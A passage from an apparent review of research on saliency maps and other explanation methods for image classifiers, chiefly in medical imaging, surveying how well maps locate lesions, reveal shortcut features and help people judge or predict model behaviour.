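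An external test can still miss shortcuts that work in both datasets. Networks could recognise patients' sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both, and differences in positioning also carried over. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease. That conclusion is partly an inference, because they measured the half of the performance that disappeared in the external test but not how much of the rest came from shared shortcuts.

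The maps were useful here because they suggested what to edit. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* also reports gradient maps that highlight tubes, wires and annotations, but identifies these only as possible shortcuts. Other shortcuts have no specific location in the image, so a map can't highlight them. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, show that the contrast and sharpness of an X-ray, which depend on the equipment, can be shortcuts for detecting COVID-19.

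### How well maps locate lesions

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) compared maps from eight saliency methods with experts' outlines of collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) and boxes around pneumonia. They scored the maps by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if a map ranks every lesion pixel above every other pixel. For comparison, they also scored a network trained to locate lesions and the average of all the lesion outlines in the training and validation data.

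| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate lesions | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI, the best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average outline | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients, the worst | 0.024 | 0.160 |

The average outline is the same for every patient and does not depend on the classifier. But these lesions tend to occur in similar places, so only XRAI clearly outperformed it.

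XRAI also failed a weight randomisation test. Its maps for a trained network and one with randomised weights were more alike than its maps for two different X-rays. For two other methods, the randomised network's maps located pneumonia better than the trained network's, so a good localisation score is weak evidence about what a classifier uses.

Arun and colleagues also penalised methods whose maps differed between two separately trained networks. This penalty is harder to justify, because faithful maps should differ if the networks rely on different features.

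Saporta and colleagues compared how well seven saliency methods and radiologists located ten findings on chest X-rays. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group outlined the same findings to measure human performance. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its overlap with the reference was on average 26.6 percent lower than the second group's. The highest point on its map fell inside the reference outline 29.4 percent less often.

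The gap varied a lot between conditions, with Grad-CAM's overlap 76.2 percent worse than the radiologists' for lung lesions but 56.1 percent better for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Grad-CAM did worst on small and irregular shapes. This may be partly because it computed a grid of 14 by 14 cells and stretched it over an image about 2,000 pixels wide, so one cell could be larger than a small lesion.

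The classifier detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's highest point fell on a device in only 36 percent of cases. The map may be imprecise, or the classifier may partly rely on other signs that a patient is seriously ill, and comparing the map with outlines of the devices can't show which.

Results for three-dimensional scans can be even worse. In the 2025 study *Medical slice transformer*, a radiologist judged that 37 of 150 Grad-CAM maps highlighted the correct slice and that none pointed to the core of the lesion.

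### Plausible maps for wrong diagnoses

Even an imprecise saliency map would be useful if it looked wrong whenever the diagnosis was wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether maps do this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, using 303,768 decisions from each of two networks. They trained the networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47 and 66 percent of the networks' positive findings were false alarms, depending on the network and where the X-rays came from.

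They measured plausibility as

enrichment = (share of the saliency inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

The next table shows how well this measure and the network's confidence separated correct findings from false alarms, for a convolutional network with Grad-CAM maps. The values are AUROCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test location | Enrichment | Confidence |
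|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Hanoi | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Adding enrichment to an error detector calibrated at the NIH did not raise AUROC by more than 0.011 at any location, and in Hanoi it lowered this network's AUROC by 0.023. Findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong at the NIH but more likely to be right in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues think much of this reversal arose because the network flagged different diseases at the two locations.

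They also show why the map adds little for this type of network. Before Grad-CAM discards negative values, its map satisfies

average of the map = class score − a constant

The attribution map shows where the evidence is, but the classifier's score already includes all of that evidence. False alarms, like correct detections, come from something in the chest that resembles disease, so their maps look similar.

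Enrichment is a crude measure, however, because a map that highlights a chest drain or the wrong lung can score as well as one that highlights the tumour. The study shows that this check doesn't catch errors, but the maps could still be faithful.

A commercial prototype provides more direct evidence that saliency maps can be unfaithful. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays so that the prototype's AUROC fell by 8.6 percent while its saliency maps stayed the same.

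### Missed cancers in dense breasts

In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) removed lesions from mammograms to see whether the classifier needed them, which none of these localisation studies did. Dense breast tissue and many cancers both look white on a mammogram, so dense tissue can hide a cancer. If saliency maps are also worse for dense breasts, they are less useful for the patients whose mammograms are hardest to read.

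The audit used 1,345 views of breasts with cancer, 632 of them showing dense breasts. Jaheen trained three architectures, ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B3 and ConvNeXt-T, to tell malignant from benign lesions, and tested them on patients not used in training. The average AUROC was 0.755 for dense breasts and 0.820 for non-dense breasts.

Grad-CAM's highest point was within 5 millimetres of the cancer in 44 percent of the views of dense breasts and 58 percent of the other views. Integrated Gradients and occlusion had similar gaps. But calcifications, which are clusters of tiny calcium specks, made up 58.7 percent of the lesions in dense breasts and 31.8 percent in the others, and the maps located them less well than solid masses. Adjusting for lesion type, size and other differences between the cases reduced the Grad-CAM gap from 14.1 to 7.6 percentage points. The remaining gap was not significant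 after correction for multiple tests.

A second score compares the amount of saliency inside and outside the lesion:

energy lift = log₂(saliency per lesion pixel / saliency per pixel in the rest of the breast)

On this score, the same adjustment removed 81 percent of the gap for Grad-CAM, all of it for Integrated Gradients and 54 percent for occlusion. Lesion type accounted for 88 percent of the change, a figure that applies to energy lift and not to the 14-point gap in hits.

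The gap for occlusion remained significant, mostly because of EfficientNet. However, the main analysis assumed that lesion type and the other factors affect all three methods equally, and a statistical test supported dropping this assumption. Without it, none of the remaining gaps in energy lift was significant.

It's also debatable whether to adjust for lesion type. Dense tissue hides some cancers, so density may influence which types of lesion doctors find. If so, the adjustment removes part of density's effect. When Jaheen adjusted only for factors that density can't influence, such as the angle of the view, 63 percent of Grad-CAM's gap in energy lift remained.

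Two further tests help to find out whether the map or the classifier is at fault. The first is a deletion test, the symmetric relevance gain with ROAD's interpolation. It is positive if removing the most salient pixels lowers the cancer score more than removing the least salient ones. The second measures how much the classifier depends on the lesion:

lesion reliance = (fall in the score without the lesion) − (average fall without a region of the same shape elsewhere)

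The combination of results suggests why a map misses a lesion:

| Deletion test | Removing the lesion | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Hardly lowers the score | The classifier uses something else |
| Near zero | Lowers the score a lot | The map omits what the classifier uses |
| Near zero | Hardly lowers the score | Possibly both |

If both tests give clearly positive results, the classifier may use several features and the map may show only some of them.

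The deletion result was positive in 94 to 99 percent of views and, after adjustment, did not differ significantly between dense and other breasts. Lesion reliance was 0.34 lower in dense breasts on the scale of the calibrated raw score, or 0.24 lower after adjustment. The classifier therefore probably relied less on some of the missed lesions. Maps from networks with random weights showed no density gap, so the image alone doesn't explain the gap.

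This evidence is limited because even an edge detector can often produce a positive deletion result. The lesion test also replaces the lesion with surrounding tissue, which may resemble the cancer in a dense breast, so the score could fall less even if the classifier had used the lesion. Every view in the test contained cancer, so a lower score was always a move away from the correct answer. This makes the test a closer measure of reliance than an ordinary occlusion score, although it doesn't count how many diagnoses became wrong.

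### Edited images and expert review

Outlines are less useful in dermatology, where several signs can overlap in one mole and others, like colour balance, affect the whole picture. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, therefore used counterfactual images, which are edited versions of a picture that change a classifier's answer. They examined five skin cancer classifiers, including two from smartphone apps:

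1. For each classifier, train an image generator to produce two versions of a photograph, one that the classifier considers benign and one that it considers malignant.
2. Discard pairs that don't have this effect or that contain visible artefacts.
3. Show the remaining pairs in random order to two dermatologists, who independently record what differs without knowing which version the classifier considers malignant.
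4. Count how often each difference appears in thousands of pairs.

Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most common difference for all five classifiers, and dermatologists also treat it as a warning sign. But the classifiers also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

The counts don't rank the features by importance, because they also depend on how many photographs a feature applies to, what the generator tends to change and what dermatologists notice. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that it can be hard to tell whether an edit reflects the classifier or the generator.

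Rahman and colleagues tested a similar audit on classifiers whose targets they knew. Their generator has an adjustable setting for each of seven signs of melanoma. At first, the audit failed on a network trained to detect a blue-white veil, identifying blood vessels and pigmentation instead. But the network's training pictures differed more in blood vessels than in the veil, so the audit may have correctly identified what the network had learned. TCAV passed this test, probably because its example pictures had the same flaw.

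They then trained 16 networks on pairs of images that differed mainly in one sign. The audit identified the intended sign in all 16 networks, and TCAV identified it in 11. TCAV failed partly because only averaging and a linear formula follow the last layers of some networks. In those networks, the derivative along a concept's direction is the same for every picture, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

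The audit also compared the melanoma classifiers with 18 networks trained on shuffled labels, which had learned nothing about melanoma. Eleven of these networks responded more to pigmentation than to any other sign, but the response was about four times as strong in the real classifiers, after adjustment for the spread of each network's scores. More pigmentation raised the melanoma score in all 21 classifiers trained on two large datasets, which supports the finding by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues. However, the pigmentation setting changed the veil more than it changed pigmentation, so the effect may not come from pigmentation alone.

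Edited X-rays have the same problem. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) added single diseases to normal chest X-rays, and two radiology readers rated 93 percent of the results as realistic. Adding one disease raised several classifiers' scores for others. In one model, adding a lung mass raised the scores for other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. But for most other diseases, the generator also enlarged the heart in 35 to 50 percent of images, so a higher score for an enlarged heart could be correct.

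Training on the edited images gave further evidence that these responses were harmful. The new model responded less to unrelated diseases, and its AUROC on data from other hospitals improved for five of six diseases. However, the extra training images may have helped in other ways too. The model also now tended to underestimate one disease when another was present.

Editing images can also reveal a shortcut that an ordinary accuracy test misses because the test images contain the same bias. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes classifiers that could use the direction of the X-ray beam as a clue to fluid around the lungs. Its measure of dependence on this shortcut is based on how predictions change when an image generator reverses the beam direction. Under the strongest bias, the measure was 0.593, and it fell to 0.115 after training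 with the reversed images.

Most of these audits measure sensitivity, since they track changes in the output. DEPICT's tests on chest X-rays came closer to measuring reliance, as did the work of Rane and colleagues, who found that the share of accuracy that depended on a planted microscope lens grew as more of the melanoma training images contained it. Their ICON scores clearly separated a network trained with the lens in 40 percent of these images from a clean one, while three other concept methods showed only small and inconsistent differences.

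## Whether people can learn a model's reliance from saliency maps

In practice, people judge a model from a few saliency maps. Their judgement can be wrong even if every map is faithful, because a map shows only where the evidence is. If it highlights a fox's ears, the model may be responding to their shape, their colour or the texture of the fur. The few photographs they see may also not contain a shortcut that the model relies on.

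A plausible map can mislead too. If it outlines the horse, people may stop looking for other explanations.

### Captions on photographs

Kim and colleagues, who introduced TCAV, tested whether people can tell from saliency maps which of two features matters more to a network. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In one version of the dataset, every caption named the correct class. In the others, they replaced each correct caption with a random word, such as "rabbit", with probability p. They trained four networks, each with a different value of p.

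Each network could learn to use the caption, the rest of the picture or both. Its accuracy on photographs without captions gave an estimate of which it used, because a network that depends on captions should do badly without them. For cabs, all four networks appeared to use the picture more than the caption. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with p, so the networks seemed to use the picture more when the captions were less reliable. TCAV's scores for the caption and picture concepts closely matched these results.

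Kim and colleagues then recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person judged one network, trained with either p = 0 or p = 1, in six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two kinds of map, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, the person saw four photographs with their maps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales, and rated their confidence.

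The maps conveyed the more important concept only 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, people's importance ratings for the two concepts did not differ significantly, or people rated the wrong concept higher. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one kind of map led to the correct answer, the other did not, so comparing the two would not have helped.

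The reference answers are only approximate, because a network that recognises cabs accurately without captions may still use captions when they are present. With p = 0, the caption and the picture carry the same information about the class, like the couch and the television, and the network may use both. People who thought that the caption mattered more to this network may therefore have been partly right. Writing "cucumber" on a photograph of a cab would have been a stricter test. But this objection hardly applies to the network trained with p = 1, because its captions were all random words. People did not see a difference between picture and caption for that network's cabs either.

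### Finding a faulty model

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people, most with some machine learning experience, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog breed classifiers. They saw photographs with the predicted breed and a saliency map, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready for sale. One model was normal. Another was trained on photographs in which each breed always appeared against its own background, such as a canyon for beagles. The table shows the average ratings.

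| Kind of map | Normal model | Model trained with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the testers rated the shortcut model much lower than the normal model, and most said this was because the map did not highlight the part they expected. With Integrated Gradients, they rated the shortcut model slightly higher. Adebayo and colleagues stress that some testers still recommended the shortcut model. The testers more firmly rejected models with other faults, such as random weights in the last layer, but mainly because those models predicted the wrong breeds.

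The study had no group without maps, so it can't show how much the maps contributed. The repeated backgrounds alone may have made participants suspicious.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar study that included such a group. Its 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group that the model might use a shortcut. The table gives the median ratings on the same kind of scale.

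| Shown to participants | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective without a warning, and that with a warning only people who saw TCAV scores rejected the shortcut model. But the maps seem to have helped somewhat, since people with SmoothGrad maps gave the shortcut model a median rating one point below the normal model's, the same gap as with TCAV. People who had a warning and TCAV scores rated both models lower. Still, the SmoothGrad group's median of 3 for the shortcut model is neutral, and an undecided tester may not stop a faulty model from going into use.

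*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts after all. But its evidence is a computed score, and a program can detect differences between explanations that a person would overlook.

### Judging individual predictions

People also use saliency maps to decide whether to accept a prediction. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this with 320 lay people. Everyone saw a photograph with the network's predicted label and its confidence, and answered whether the label was correct. Most participants also saw one of four aids:

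- a Grad-CAM map;
- an extremal perturbation map, which marks a small set of pixels chosen to maximise the class score;
- a heat map from a separate program that finds the most noticeable object and ignores the classifier;
- the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class.

| Shown besides label and confidence | Correct on ImageNet | Correct on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
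| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On dog breeds, people were significantly less accurate when shown extremal perturbation maps or similar photographs than when shown nothing extra. Most lay people can't tell similar breeds apart, so a highlighted body or a photograph of a similar dog may have made a wrong label look reasonable.

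These averages include many difficult pictures, and a third of the pictures had small alterations designed to fool the network. When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results to match ordinary ImageNet photographs, people were right 84.8 percent of the time with only the label and confidence, and up to 88.8 percent with heat maps. But the map that doesn't depend on the classifier also helped, so at least part of the benefit may have come from drawing attention to the object, which can make the label easier to check without teaching people anything about the model.

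A small follow-up study with 11 machine learning researchers gave a similar ranking. They were right 68 percent of the time with Grad-CAM and 77 percent with similar photographs, but none worked without an aid.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tried to keep people from using their own knowledge by showing them photographs of birds without the species names. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, covering several kinds of explanation. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM, they believed 72 percent of the correct predictions and 67 percent of the wrong ones.

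In another task, participants saw maps for four possible species and had to pick the correct one. With Grad-CAM, they succeeded 71 percent of the time when the network was right, but only 26 percent when it was wrong, compared with 25 percent for guessing. These maps therefore hardly helped people notice errors. The study had no group without maps, because those participants would have had no information to use, so it doesn't show that maps increase trust.

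The maps may have been faithful despite this result. A faithful map for a wrong prediction shows the evidence for the wrong species and may contain no clue to the right one. When participants had to pick the species the network had predicted, they succeeded in 54 percent of the cases where the network was wrong, about twice the chance rate. They had learned something about the network's output, but this didn't help them find the correct species.

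How well people do at such tasks depends on the kind of map. In small surveys reported in *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods* (Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues, 2021), people tried to pick the map for an animal's true class from four maps. They succeeded 44 percent of the time with Grad-CAM and 22 percent of the time with Integrated Gradients, which is slightly below the 25 percent expected by chance.

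People may want explanations even when the explanations are of little use. Participants in the HIVE studies would give up explanations only for a more accurate model, by an average of 6 percentage points in low-risk settings and 11 in high-risk ones.

### Predicting what a model will do

The best evidence that saliency maps can teach people about a model comes from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021). They asked 1,150 people to predict a classifier's output, whether or not that output was correct. In each of three sessions, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted its output for seven new photographs without maps.

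One control group saw no maps. Another saw maps that highlighted visually striking regions without using the classifier, in case any heat map made people pay more attention. There were three tasks:

- **Husky or wolf:** the classifier used the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- **Leaves:** the classifier distinguished two plant families that are hard for non-experts to tell apart.
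- **Foxes:** an ImageNet classifier often confused red foxes with kit foxes.

The table shows how often participants predicted the output correctly in the final session.

| Map during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
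| Integrated Gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |

Over all three sessions, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and occlusion significantly improved predictions for huskies and wolves. SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient did so for leaves, and no method did for foxes.

The husky result is hard to explain unless people learned the classifier's rule. The classifier was wrong on half of the photographs, so recognising the animals didn't help, and neither did the map that ignores the classifier. Participants therefore learned what the output was sensitive to, but not how much the classifier relied on it.

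Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed for foxes because saliency maps show where to look but not what to look for. Snow looks very different from grass, so highlighting the background is enough to reveal the rule. The ears of two fox species look much more alike, and highlighting them does not show which detail matters. In support, they found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more similar. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three pairs of classes, which also differed in other ways.

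Less faithful maps don't seem to be the reason, since deletion scores were no worse for the foxes. In the two tasks where maps helped, some of the methods with the best deletion scores were the least useful. Nguyen and colleagues found a similarly weak relationship between people's performance and how well the maps located the object, as did the HIVE studies. Automatic scores are therefore a poor guide to which maps will help people.

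### Clinicians and a biased model

Most participants in these studies had no special knowledge of the images, so experts might use the maps better. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a model's predictions with heat maps and 231 to see the predictions alone, as The Hospitalist reports.

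Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two cases came without an AI prediction, to measure the clinicians' normal accuracy (Physician's Weekly, 2023). Six others came with predictions, some from systematically biased models.

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard model's predictions, shown with heat maps, raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with no AI. This figure combines the effects of the predictions and the maps, so it doesn't show that the maps helped. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and according to the paper's summary, the explanations did not reduce the harm.

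A heat map can help a clinician catch a model's mistake only if the map looks different when the model is wrong and the clinician knows what the difference means. Chapagai and colleagues found that maps for false alarms on chest X-rays look much like maps for correct findings, so even an expert may see little difference. But the clinicians in this study worked from written cases, and people who use the same model every day might learn to recognise its typical errors.

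### Giving people global scores

A global score avoids some of these difficulties because it summarises many images and measures a named concept, so the reader doesn't have to guess what a highlighted region means. But there is little evidence that people learn more from such scores. In the caption experiment, Kim and colleagues compared TCAV scores with the network's behaviour but did not show the scores to participants, so the experiment compares a computed score with people's reading of maps, not people who read scores with people who read maps.

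The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues gave people TCAV scores, and those who had been warned about shortcuts did best. But TCAV requires someone to think of testing the right concept. Colin and colleagues describe a study with synthetic images in which concept-based explanations were no better than no explanation at helping people identify the features that biased a model.

More recent work still tests maps of single images. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) showed 200 participants from 21 countries heat maps of photographs with at least two objects, without telling them which object each map was meant to highlight. This tests whether people can read a map, but it doesn't test whether they can work out what a model relies on across a dataset.

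None of these studies gave people a ranking of concepts by reliance, such as the one DEPICT produces, so they didn't test whether a ranking would help readers more than maps do. A useful trial would show one group maps from a faulty model, another group a ranking for the same model, and a third only its predictions, then ask each group how the model would perform without the shortcut. Some of the rankings should be incorrect, because a list of named concepts with exact scores may be easier to understand than a heat map but just as easy to believe when it is wrong.
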